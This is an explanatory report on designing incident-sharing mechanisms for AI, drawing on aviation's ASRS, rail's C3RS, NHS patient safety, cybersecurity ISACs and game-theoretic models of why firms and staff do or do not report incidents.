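# Designing incident-sharing mechanisms: lessons for AI from aviation, cybersecurity and other sectors

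## What incident-sharing mechanisms are and where they came from

An incident-sharing mechanism is the organisation, rules and tools through which people who know that something went wrong, or nearly did, tell others who face the same risk. The best-known mechanisms are in aviation. Nuclear operators, railways, hospitals, banks, vehicle regulators and computer-security teams have built their own, some decades old, and governments and companies are now asking what an equivalent for artificial intelligence should look like.

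Incident-sharing mechanisms exist because a near miss at one organisation often precedes a similar accident at another that did not hear of it in time. In the early hours of 6 July 1978, bed linen stored against an electric heater caught fire in a railway sleeping car at Taunton, in the west of England, killing twelve passengers and injuring sixteen. British Rail had known of the danger for five years, since an inquiry into a similar fire on a train from Glasgow to London. But the sleeping cars of its Western Region were steam-heated at the time, so the warning apparently never went there, and nobody thought to mention the earlier fire when the region converted its cars to electric heating.

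The case appears in the UK Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000), in which an expert group asked why the National Health Service (NHS) kept repeating its own mistakes. The report also describes how, at least thirteen times since 1985, staff had injected a drug meant for a vein into a patient's spine, killing or paralysing the patient, usually a child. Nobody could tell whether there had been more cases, because there was no full central record.

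### Incidents, near misses, reporting and sharing

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, such as a delivery van reversing out of a yard and knocking over a cyclist. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as the van stopping just short of a cyclist. Incident reporting is the notification of a designated recipient, often an authority, as when the van's owner tells the police about the collision. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among organisations that can use what they hear, as when the firms along the road meet every month to tell each other about collisions, near misses and gates with poor visibility.

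*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to define these terms more precisely. It defines reporting as formal, structured and one-way, from one party up to another, while sharing runs in several directions among equals and may be informal. It uses "disclosure" for the release of information to the public or to the people affected. The paper also separates incidents from the conditions that precede them. The blind gate is a hazard, and a blind gate on a busy cycle route is a hazardous situation, but an incident occurs only when a van and a bicycle arrive at the same time.

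There is less agreement on what counts as a "near miss". The Department of Health group counted any sequence of events that stopped short of injury, whether because someone caught the mistake or through luck. Wei and Heim describe a near miss as generally ending without harm because of something outside the system's control. AI incident definitions also differ on whether to include near misses at all. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the public AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the definitions in the European Union's AI Act and from the OECD require harm to have already happened. Those definitions exclude many events if AI resembles medicine, where one estimate cited by Wei and Heim has near misses occurring up to 300 times as often as harm.

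### The reporting loop

Organizations can learn from each other's incidents only if every step in a cycle works. Somebody has to notice the incident and report it, and the recipient has to protect the reporter and the information. Somebody then has to work out why the incident happened and pass the lesson on to others, who have to act on it. They then watch for the next incident, and the cycle repeats.

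Incidents can be hard to notice. In high-risk surgery, small slips add up to a serious risk, but according to the Department of Health group they are so slight that clinicians hardly notice them, and most never reach even the most open reporting system. Software has a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

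An event that somebody has noticed may still go unreported. The group knew only of the spinal injections that had reached the medical literature or a drug-safety committee. Protecting reporters matters because people who suffer for reporting are unlikely to do it again, and their colleagues may be deterred too. Studies that Wei and Heim collected found that people feared the consequences of reporting even in anonymous systems, and that this fear also affects an organisation's internal reporting when the law requires the organisation to send named reports to government.

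People can work hard to fix a safety problem and still misdiagnose it. When violence became commonplace at one NHS psychiatric unit, managers fitted more locks, tightened security and installed a new seclusion room. The team that later turned the unit round told the Department of Health group that the violence was a symptom of a breakdown in care, and that the locks had made matters worse. An incident-sharing mechanism that collected every assault on the ward and passed on the managers' diagnosis would have spread the wrong lesson.

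Taunton was a failure to pass on a lesson, but the group thought the loop most often broke at the last step, acting on the lesson. In one hospital, staff washed out a patient's urinary tract with plain water instead of a special fluid, and the patient had a fatal heart attack in the operating theatre. Details of the death went to all relevant hospitals. Within a few months, staff at a hospital only 30 miles away almost made the same mistake, but somebody noticed just in time. The bags of different fluids still looked identical from a distance, as the surgeon pointed out.

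The group's best example of a lesson being learned and acted on concerned cot death. Research from several countries, including work from Bristol published in 1990, found fewer deaths among babies who slept on their backs, contrary to the advice that health professionals had been giving. An official expert panel reviewed the evidence in October 1991, and a national campaign began that December. Cot deaths halved, which the group estimated had saved more than 3,000 lives in six years. The example makes learning from incidents look slightly easier than it usually is, because parents could follow one simple instruction immediately, while most lessons require an organisation to buy or redesign something or retrain its staff.

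### Learning and accountability

An incident-sharing mechanism can serve two purposes, learning and accountability. A learning system aims to prevent recurrence, usually without penalising the reporter. An accountability system lets an authority correct or penalise those responsible. Both ultimately aim to improve safety, since the threat of a penalty may deter carelessness, but they require different things from the person who knows what happened. To impose a fine, an authority needs a name, a date and a legal duty to report, all of which someone with an embarrassing near miss to describe would rather avoid.

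Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, and the conflict affects most of them. The first two columns below give their framework, and the other two give the choices that each purpose tends to lead to, though there are exceptions in practice.

| Dimension | Options | Learning | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability for harm | Prevent the next event | Correct or penalise after the last one |
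| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, staff, companies, governments | Staff or companies report to a body without regulatory power | Companies or the public report to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | No clear lean | No clear lean |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
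| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Companies identified; anonymity mainly for outside witnesses |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Audit and regulatory action |

The framework is useful partly because proposals often omit some of its dimensions. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on AI incident reporting against it and found only three that addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory.

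They also found that systems which pursue both goals are rare, citing the WHO's (2005) guidelines on medical incident reporting. This is because, as their example shows, a company will not volunteer its errors to an agency that may fine it.

There is little sign that accountability alone prevented fatal errors in spinal injections. A doctor was prosecuted for manslaughter over an injection given in 1990. MDU Journal's *Patient safety and a just culture* counts eleven deaths from the same error, with the cancer drug vincristine, in the 16 years to 2001, and concludes that prosecuting the doctors was not the solution. That conclusion is unsurprising because the journal belongs to a body that defends doctors, and the count does not show that prosecution made anything worse.

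Evidence also supports using reporting to hold companies accountable. A 2023 analysis by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that US laws requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of data breaches cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred sloppy security. Legal duties also generate many reports, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers required by law to report submit 90% of those in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

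Many sectors therefore run several reporting systems side by side. US airlines must notify a federal investigator of accidents, while pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a separate body. US nuclear plants must by law report to their regulator, and governments exchange lessons from nuclear plants through the International Atomic Energy Agency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends the same approach for AI, with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting channels under common standards. It argues that each kind has gaps on its own. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for instance, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

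### Origins

People first used incident reporting for safety and later adapted it to security, where the cause is an attacker rather than an error. Some of the main mechanisms were set up soon after a single disaster, while others were set up after failures accumulated over time or were copied from another sector.

| Sector | Mechanism | Founded | Run by | Reporting | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
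| Aviation (US) | Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | 1975 | NASA, the space agency, for the aviation regulator | Voluntary | An airliner crash near Washington in 1974 |
| Nuclear power (US) | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 1979 | Plant operators | Voluntary membership | The Three Mile Island reactor accident earlier that year |
| Cybersecurity, first in finance (US) | Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) | 1999 | Member organisations in each sector | Mostly voluntary | A 1998 presidential directive on threats to critical infrastructure |
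| Healthcare (England) | National Reporting and Learning System | 2003 | National Patient Safety Agency | Largely voluntary | The 2000 expert report on recurring errors |
| Rail (US) | Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) | 2007, as a pilot | NASA, for the rail regulator | Voluntary | No single accident; the regulator took ASRS as its model |
| Road transport (US) | Standing General Order on crash reporting | 2021 | The road safety regulator | Mandatory for companies | Crashes involving driver-assistance and automated-driving software |

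The English case shows how long it can take to get from diagnosing a problem to running a working system. In November 2000, ministers told Parliament that they had agreed to all the expert group's recommendations and planned to have a mandatory system for reporting errors and near misses by the end of 2001 (Hansard, 2000). On 4 January 2001, a young man at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham received vincristine into the spine, the error that the group had singled out the year before, and died. The official inquiry made 48 recommendations, summarised in PSNet's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (2013). According to the dates in Cousins's *A failure to learn from our mistakes puts patients at risk*, the new safety agency opened later in 2001, but the reporting system did not follow until 2003. Most reporting remained voluntary under the new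 system.

Liam Donaldson, who had chaired the expert group, returned to the subject a decade later with Noble in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*. They described the error as intractable for nearly 40 years and partly blamed a failure to communicate solutions within and between countries. They also blamed a lack of robust equipment that would make the injection physically impossible, which reporting alone cannot provide.

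AI developers are now in something like British Rail's position. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that when one organisation discovers a failure or attack, the others often don't learn of it until it recurs. The paper ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, based on scores from 14 experts at a workshop. That heading combines three priorities that the experts scored separately and the paper merged afterwards. The experts placed governments passing threat intelligence to AI companies second, an ISAC-style body for AI seventh, and protocols for reporting incidents outside the top ten.

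## Why companies and staff keep incidents to themselves

The organisation that discovers a failure first bears the cost of telling the others, while the others get most of the benefit. A self-interested company or employee in that position reports an incident only if

B > p × C + e

where B is the reporter's own benefit from reporting, p is the probability that the report exposes the reporter, C is what exposure would cost and e is the effort of reporting. The benefit to everybody else does not appear in the inequality, which is why people can rationally withhold information that would be worth a lot to others.

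### The calculation for one firm and for two

Suppose a software firm has had a break-in and is deciding whether to tell an industry group. The group's advice and goodwill are worth $20,000 to the firm. Writing the report takes $10,000 of staff time, and there is a 5% chance that the report leaks and names the firm, which would then lose $1 million of business. The expected cost of reporting is 5% of $1 million plus $10,000, or $60,000. This exceeds the $20,000 benefit, so the firm stays silent. Better confidentiality would make reporting worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a leak below 1%. If the report took $25,000 of staff time, the firm would not send it even to a group that never leaked.

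Reports shared in confidence do sometimes leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes how Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in January 2003, saying CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

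Suppose two rival firms have each had a break-in that the other could learn from. As in the first example, reporting costs each firm $40,000 more than it gets back directly. Hearing the other's report is worth $100,000 to each firm.

| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | Gains $60,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| **Firm stays silent** | Gains $100,000 | Gains nothing |

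The firm is $40,000 better off staying silent, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both stay silent and gain nothing. If both had shared, each would have gained $60,000.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) extends it to groups of any size. In the simplest version, each firm gains G from every other firm that shares and loses L by sharing itself. With N firms, each is better off when all share than when none do if G is greater than L/(N − 1). In a group of ten with the figures above, each firm earns $860,000 if all ten share, but a firm that withholds while the other nine share earns $900,000. Adding firms to the group makes universal sharing more valuable to each of them, but each still avoids losing L by withholding. Rivalry can increase L, because a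 firm that knows how to stop an attack may win customers when the attack hits a competitor.

Each kind of design tries to change a different part of the inequality.

| Part of the inequality | Designs that change it |
|---|---|
| Benefit of reporting (B) | Useful analysis in return, feedback, warnings for contributors only, subsidies |
| Probability of exposure (p) | De-identification, a trusted intermediary, limits on who sees reports |
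| Cost of exposure (C) | Safe harbour, just culture |
| Effort (e) | Short forms, clear criteria, automatic data collection |
| Cost of staying silent, which counts towards B | Legal duties backed by audits and fines |

Some mechanisms change more than one variable. According to Wei and Heim, NASA lowers p by de-identifying the reports that pilots send to ASRS, and C is lower because the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use those reports for enforcement.

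Legal duties instead penalize companies for not reporting. In the example, a $500,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of discovery would add $50,000 to the benefit of reporting, enough to outweigh the $40,000 shortfall. But the authority must be able to discover unreported incidents. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a model by Laube and Böhme in which audits and sanctions make society better off only under certain conditions, such as low disclosure costs and firms whose security depends heavily on each other's.

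### When sharing replaces security spending and when it adds to it

The two-firm example takes each firm's security budget as fixed. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) lets the budgets vary. In its model, each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the expected loss from a breach plus the spending itself. Each firm also shares some fraction of its security information, and its spending protects the other firm only to the extent that it shares. The model assumes that sharing takes no effort and carries no risk of embarrassment, and that a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other.

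In the simplest case, a partner's information fully replaces some of a firm's own spending. If firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it knows, firm 1 is as safe as if it had spent an extra θ₂x₂, so it cuts its own budget by that amount. In one of the paper's examples, two firms would spend 10 and 8 on their own. When firm 1 shares a quarter of its information and firm 2 shares half, their spending falls to 6.86 (misprinted in the paper as 6.99) and 6.29. Both are as secure as before, for 27% less money in total. Together they would do best by spending 14.86 instead of 13.14, but neither firm takes into account the protection its spending gives the other.

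That result assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. If the firms can choose, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 has to spend 8 again. Half of that spending benefits firm 1, which can then spend 6 instead of 6.86. Firm 2 has a similar reason to stop, so the two return to spending 10 and 8. In the inequality, exposure and effort are zero here, but B is negative because helping a partner protect itself leads the partner to spend less, which leaves less to learn from it. A promise of confidentiality would not solve this problem. Gordon and colleagues analyse a remedy that charges each firm for the other's actual losses, less a fixed subsidy. This requires the sharing group to know how large those losses were.

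Sharing can also make firms more or less secure, depending on how well spending prevents breaches. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. In another, the probability falls. The firm's total expected cost falls in both examples, so lower security spending after firms join a sharing group does not by itself mean the group has failed.

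Gal-Or and Ghose add customers to the model and get a very different result. Their two firms sell similar but not identical products that compete with each other. The firms decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing can lead to leaks that drive customers away. But when a firm's rival shares, demand for the firm's own product rises, because customers have more confidence in companies that cooperate on security. Under these assumptions, sharing and investment reinforce each other, and if one firm does more of either, the other does more of both.

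The effect is stronger for larger firms and in more competitive markets. When one firm shares information, its competitor's product becomes more attractive. The competitor can then raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. The more interchangeable the products, the more both firms gain from the reduced pressure to cut prices.

This depends heavily on how customers react. If sharing by one firm reduces demand for the other's product, the firms in the model share nothing. The model also rules out complete silence by assuming that the first small amount of sharing raises demand by more than leaks reduce it. If security costs grow with sales, sharing lowers the rival's costs and lets it compete harder on price, so free-riding can return. Even in the favourable version, the firms share less than would be best for society.

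Sharing therefore tends to reduce a firm's security spending when a partner provides information, such as a ready-made list of addresses to block, that replaces work the firm would otherwise have paid for. It increases spending when customers reward visible effort, or when the information shows that a particular defence is worth buying. Gordon and colleagues dismissed as unrealistic the idea that shared information makes a firm's own spending more productive. But Naghizadeh and Liu cite a 2015 paper in which Gordon and others argue that shared information can increase security investment by reducing uncertainty about it.

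*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews 12 studies of sharing, including later models that add many firms and a trusted third party that anonymises reports. It is unclear which model best fits AI developers. Wei and Heim suggest that competition may inhibit voluntary reporting in AI, but Gal-Or and Ghose would expect competition to encourage sharing if customers notice and reward it.

### Why staff stay silent

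A company can share only the incidents it knows about, and its employees also weigh the risks and effort of reporting. They may face a reprimand or damage to their careers, and they have to make the report at the end of a busy shift. Most of the survey evidence on why employees don't report comes from hospitals.

The table gives the percentage of each group in four healthcare surveys who cited each reason for not reporting incidents. The wording of the questions varied. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) covers 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) has answers from 5,810 junior doctors. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* covers 211 cancer-care staff. The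 most recent, *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers 872 nurses at one Chinese hospital, including 232 who had failed to report at least one of their own exposures.

| Reason for not reporting | Doctors, South Australia | Nurses, South Australia | Junior doctors, Japan | Cancer-care staff | Nurses who under-reported, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
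| Fear of discipline, punishment or blame | 8.3 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Reporting takes too long | 54.2 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| No feedback | 57.7 | 61.8 | 9.8 | 33.6 | – |
| Reporting changes little or nothing | 28.6 | 29.9 | 6.6 | 30.3 | – |
| Colleagues may be unsupportive | 13.8 | 20.8 | – | 39.8 | – |

In every group, between a third and just over half complained about the time that reporting takes, while the share who cited fear ranged from 6% to almost half. The figures for South Australia may be low partly because reporters there already had legal immunity. Evans and colleagues also suspected that some respondents gave socially acceptable answers.

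Fear is more prominent in the research literature. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting in 110 articles. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 of these mentions and the reporting process for 110. The count shows what researchers write about, which may differ from what stops most staff from reporting.

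The belief that nothing will come of a report seems to stem partly from experience. In Japan, 12.6% of doctors who had filed a report in the past year complained of getting no feedback, compared with 7.4% of those who had not. Doctors who had filed were also more likely to say that reporting takes time and that nothing improves. Those who had not filed were much more likely not to know the procedure (28.9% against 5.6%). Training might therefore lead doctors to file a first report, but whether they file another may depend on what happened to the first. Some doctors expect little from reporting in any case. Waring (2005) interviewed 28 specialists for *Beyond Blame* and found that both blame and a common belief that errors are inevitable inhibited reporting.

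A heavy workload can keep even people who intend to report from doing so. In South Australia, nearly half of the doctors and nearly half of the nurses said they forgot to report when the ward was busy. In the Chinese hospital, nurses who worked more night shifts were more likely to have left an exposure unreported.

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to fit into the inequality, because exposure may harm somebody other than the person reporting. Among the cancer-care staff, 53.1% felt revealing an error could humiliate a colleague. A quarter of the South Australian doctors thought nothing more needed to be done once they had discussed the case with the person involved, compared with 11.5% of the nurses. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses, nearly half said reporting somebody else's mistakes was not their responsibility.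 Keeping the reporter's name secret does little to protect a colleague if the report still makes it obvious who made the mistake.

The Chinese survey is particularly informative because reporting could benefit the nurses themselves, by getting them blood tests and drugs to prevent HIV infection. Even so, 373 of 747 exposures went unreported. The benefit seems to have had some influence, since 30.6% of the nurses who reported everything had most recently been exposed to a patient known to carry a blood-borne infection, compared with 17.7% of those who under-reported. Many of the under-reporters feared damage to their careers (42.2%) or other people finding out (39.7%). The survey covers one hospital at one point in time, but it suggests that even a large private benefit may not outweigh the reasons not to report.

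### Why firms share anyway

Companies do join sharing groups, although the simplest models predict no voluntary sharing. Nineteen leading technology companies announced an ISAC for their industry in January 2001. InfraGard, an FBI-led group, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 in February 2003.

Some members of sharing groups take more than they contribute. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC. Still, some firms did share, although the basic model predicts that none would. The models may omit part of B, and the usual candidates for the missing part are reputation, reciprocity and personal trust. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information* set out to test whether these three factors influence how much people share, among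 262 participants in one ISAC.

Concern for reputation can discourage a firm from reporting a breach or encourage it to report. In a 2002 industry report cited by Gal-Or and Ghose, IT executives said they worried more about the effect of breaches on customers' trust than about the financial losses. That worry is a reason to hide a breach. But reporting to a body like CERT can also show customers that a firm takes security seriously, which gives a firm a reason to report if it expects customers to see it that way.

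Firms in the same industry deal with each other repeatedly, so reciprocity can make sharing worthwhile. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example face the same choice every year, and each shares only as long as the other has always shared. A firm that hides an incident gets $100,000 this year instead of $60,000, but nothing in later years. Sharing is the better choice for any firm that values a dollar next year at more than 40 cents today.

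When a firm reports no incidents, others cannot easily tell whether it had none or is hiding them. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms can sustain sharing even with imperfect monitoring, provided they value future benefits enough. Either an outside body rates how complete each firm's reports are, or the firms tell each other whom they suspect of holding back. The proof shows that suitable rules exist, but real groups may not find or follow them.

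Employees may tell a trusted friend at another company something that neither employer has formally agreed to share. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged this and mentioned small groups of chief security officers who met regularly and informally. They left such sharing out of their model because, although useful, it is "unpredictable and ephemeral". It also does little for a company whose staff have no friends in such groups.

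## Who should receive the reports

Who receives a report largely determines how likely the reporter is to be exposed and how much exposure would harm them. A regulator can fine a company or withdraw a pilot's licence, an employer can dismiss an employee, and a competitor can use bad news to win customers. A body that can do none of these things is safer to tell, but it can't order anybody to fix the problem.

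### Four kinds of recipient

| Recipient | Reasons to report to it | Reasons to stay silent | What it can do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The law often requires it | Fines, lost licences | Investigate, penalise, order changes |
| Public body without regulatory power | It cannot punish and has no commercial stake | Doubts that anything will change | Warn, study, publish |
| Industry association | Members understand the technology and face the same risks | Competitors belong to it | Pass lessons to members, though outsiders may not hear them |
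| Company, such as an employer or insurer | It is close at hand and can act fast | Reprisals, higher premiums | Fix its own problems, though other companies may not hear of them |

Wei and Heim note that regulators may have a reason not to ask for reports, because a long list of incidents can damage the regulators' own reputation. But Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports.

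Most people report a problem to a company first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Employees have more to lose, and US rail unions have consistently said that workers are reluctant to use the railroads' own safety hotlines because they fear retribution, according to Transport Topics' *Norfolk Southern Piloting Anonymous Employee Safety Hotline*.

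Insurers are another possible commercial host. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents. It also suggests that they could require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, which would give them leverage that a voluntary system lacks. But they would have this leverage only after a loss, because a near miss produces no claim.

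An industry association can move quickly and knows its field. But in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a critique of a proposed AI incident exchange called SAFE, Gabriel Accascina warns that an association built by leading companies will reflect their concerns, and that if only members learn from incidents, everyone else will repeat known mistakes. Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, wants public institutions to help design SAFE from the start. As a precedent, Accascina cites the coordination of internet addresses, which the US government began moving to private leadership in 1998, and says the arrangement took roughly twenty years to gain international legitimacy.

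### How NASA came to run ASRS

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain. All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to Aviation Safety's *ASRS*. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

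According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the United crew reported the danger to a new company programme that took anonymous reports. United alerted its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, but nobody had a generally accepted way to get the information quickly to the rest of the industry. The FAA had apparently heard about the danger before the crash, so reporting to a body with authority was not enough, and someone also had to be responsible for telling the other airlines.

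The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then recommended a national reporting system. The FAA set up its own programme in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and issued a circular in May announcing that reporting would be confidential and non-punitive. By August it had signed an agreement for NASA to collect and analyse the reports instead. Because the FAA changed course so quickly, its own programme offers little evidence of how pilots would have responded to a regulator receiving their reports.

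Under the agreement, the FAA pays for ASRS and grants reporters limited immunity, while NASA sets policy and runs the system. ASRS began operating on 15 April 1976. Wei and Heim credit its success partly to NASA's lack of power over airlines and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

ASRS received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and 8,846 in February 2026. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Pilots sent 95% of the reports in March 1996 but 69% in February 2026, when flight attendants sent 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

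One report came from Accascina, a pilot who had flown through a corner of controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out the part of an instruction that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could easily mishear the same words in heavier traffic. Accascina reported it to NASA because the agency had no enforcement power and no interest in assigning blame, and because filing promptly brought some immunity.

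### The rail copy

The US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), pays an independent public body to receive reports for its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which is modeled on ASRS. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics received them until 2010, and NASA has received them since. The FRA moved C3RS from a pilot to full operation in 2014.

Suppose a train driver misses a temporary speed restriction. The driver typically has three working days to send NASA a report. NASA's analysts check that the report qualifies, phone the driver if details are missing and remove anything that identifies the driver. They wait at least 30 days before sending the report to a peer review team at the railroad, which usually includes managers, union representatives and an inspector from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The team looks for the cause and recommends changes,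 and the railroad decides whether to make them. If the report meets the conditions, neither the railroad nor the FRA punishes the driver. The protection does not cover events that injure someone, deliberate violations, or drug and alcohol use.

Congress's audit office compared the two systems in GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022).

| | ASRS | C3RS |
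|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Employees whose railroad has signed an agreement |
| Who must sign first | Nobody | The railroad, the FRA and usually the unions |
| Usual time limit | 10 days | Three working days |
| Who reviews the reports | Aviation experts under contract | The railroad's peer review team |
| Who makes the changes | The FAA and others | The railroad |
| Reports in the public database, September 2022 | About 220,500 | About 17,500 |

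### Why most railroads stayed out

By August 2022, 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined C3RS, counting separately six small railroads that shared a single agreement. Even so, the system covered about 23% of eligible employees, because Amtrak and several big commuter railroads were members. None of the seven largest freight railroads, known as Class I railroads, belonged. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific had taken part in the pilot and then left.

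GAO asked 14 railroads outside the system why they had not joined. Ten of them, including all seven Class I railroads, had their own reporting systems, and one former pilot member said running two was duplicative. The FRA responded that railroads don't share the information in their internal systems, so they can't learn from each other's incidents. Six of the 14 disliked the limits on discipline, and three of those said managers feared that employees would file reports to escape punishment. Five doubted that the system was confidential, and five said the information arrived too late.

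There were also doubts about whether C3RS worked. One railroad that left after the pilot said its close calls did not seem to be decreasing. Membership also takes staff time, and the FRA gives railroads no money for their share of the work. One passenger railroad had a 20-member review team that tried to meet twice a month but could not always find a date. Two member railroads said they had dealt with the easy problems early, and one added that managers hesitated to pay for the more expensive fixes that remained.

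Some of the complaints were about the drawbacks of an independent host. NASA's 30-day wait makes it harder for a manager to match a report to a person, but it also leaves the hazard in place longer, although NASA can warn a railroad within about five days if a report looks urgent. In a 2023 letter reported in FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*, the head of the freight railroads' association complained that NASA staff did not know enough about railroading to obtain the right information. NASA had told GAO that its reviewers each had more than ten years of relevant experience.

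Many reports lacked detail. NASA said in 2022 that 73% of the past year's reports had needed a follow-up call and that 60% of those calls had succeeded. One review team received a report that read only, "I was speeding." An employer could have asked the driver why, but the driver might not have told an employer at all.

### What the evaluations found

Seven of the eight member railroads that GAO interviewed said they had learned through C3RS of hazards they would not otherwise have known about, and five said it had improved their safety culture. At one freight railroad, managers learned from reports that trains were exceeding a temporary speed limit, and the railroad took action to stop it. But the number of reports varied widely between railroads. One passenger railroad had received five since joining in 2019, and one small freight railroad had received one.

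GAO also found that the lessons mostly reached railroads that were already members. Most of NASA's rail newsletters were not on a public website, and the annual meeting where members described their successes produced nothing that others could read. GAO recommended making C3RS safety information more accessible, and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

A larger evaluation by the Department of Transportation's research centre, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found that employees at member railroads had high trust in NASA's confidentiality. At very small railroads, however, managers could often work out who had reported from the time of day or the type of job. NASA could do little about this because so few employees could have made the report.

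Multer and colleagues also classified 232 changes that railroads made in response to reports. Administrative changes, such as new procedures or training, made up 43.5%, and signs, job aids and similar reminders made up 27.2%. Only 15.5% were engineering changes. Many review teams lacked the authority or money to do more. Some senior managers also wanted trend and risk analysis, which the teams had neither the time nor the skills to produce.

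The most favourable safety result comes from an FRA analysis, reported in CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Train accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railroads after they joined C3RS, compared with 3% at other railroads over the same period. This is encouraging but does not show that C3RS caused the difference, because railroads chose whether to join and those that did may have been improving anyway. The groups also differed, since many members carry passengers and the largest freight railroads were all in the comparison group.

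### Membership since 2022

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic gases. All seven Class I railroads pledged to join C3RS the following month. They also asked for changes, including faster reports and a way to deal with employees who repeatedly misused the system. The FRA formed a working group of railroads, unions and officials to settle the terms, but disbanded it in March 2025 after concluding that further meetings would achieve little.

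By August 2025 no Class I railroad had fully joined C3RS, although BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started partial trials (Kelley, 2025). Discipline remained a central dispute. A union representative on the working group, who described C3RS as a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program", told CBS News that the big railroads kept calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme.

Membership has changed little since. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* had 22 entries in March 2026 and 21 by August, when New Orleans Public Belt was no longer listed. The equivalent number in 2022 was 18, counting the six railroads that shared an agreement as one. Norfolk Southern is the only Class I railroad on the August list, and it is listed as a pilot.

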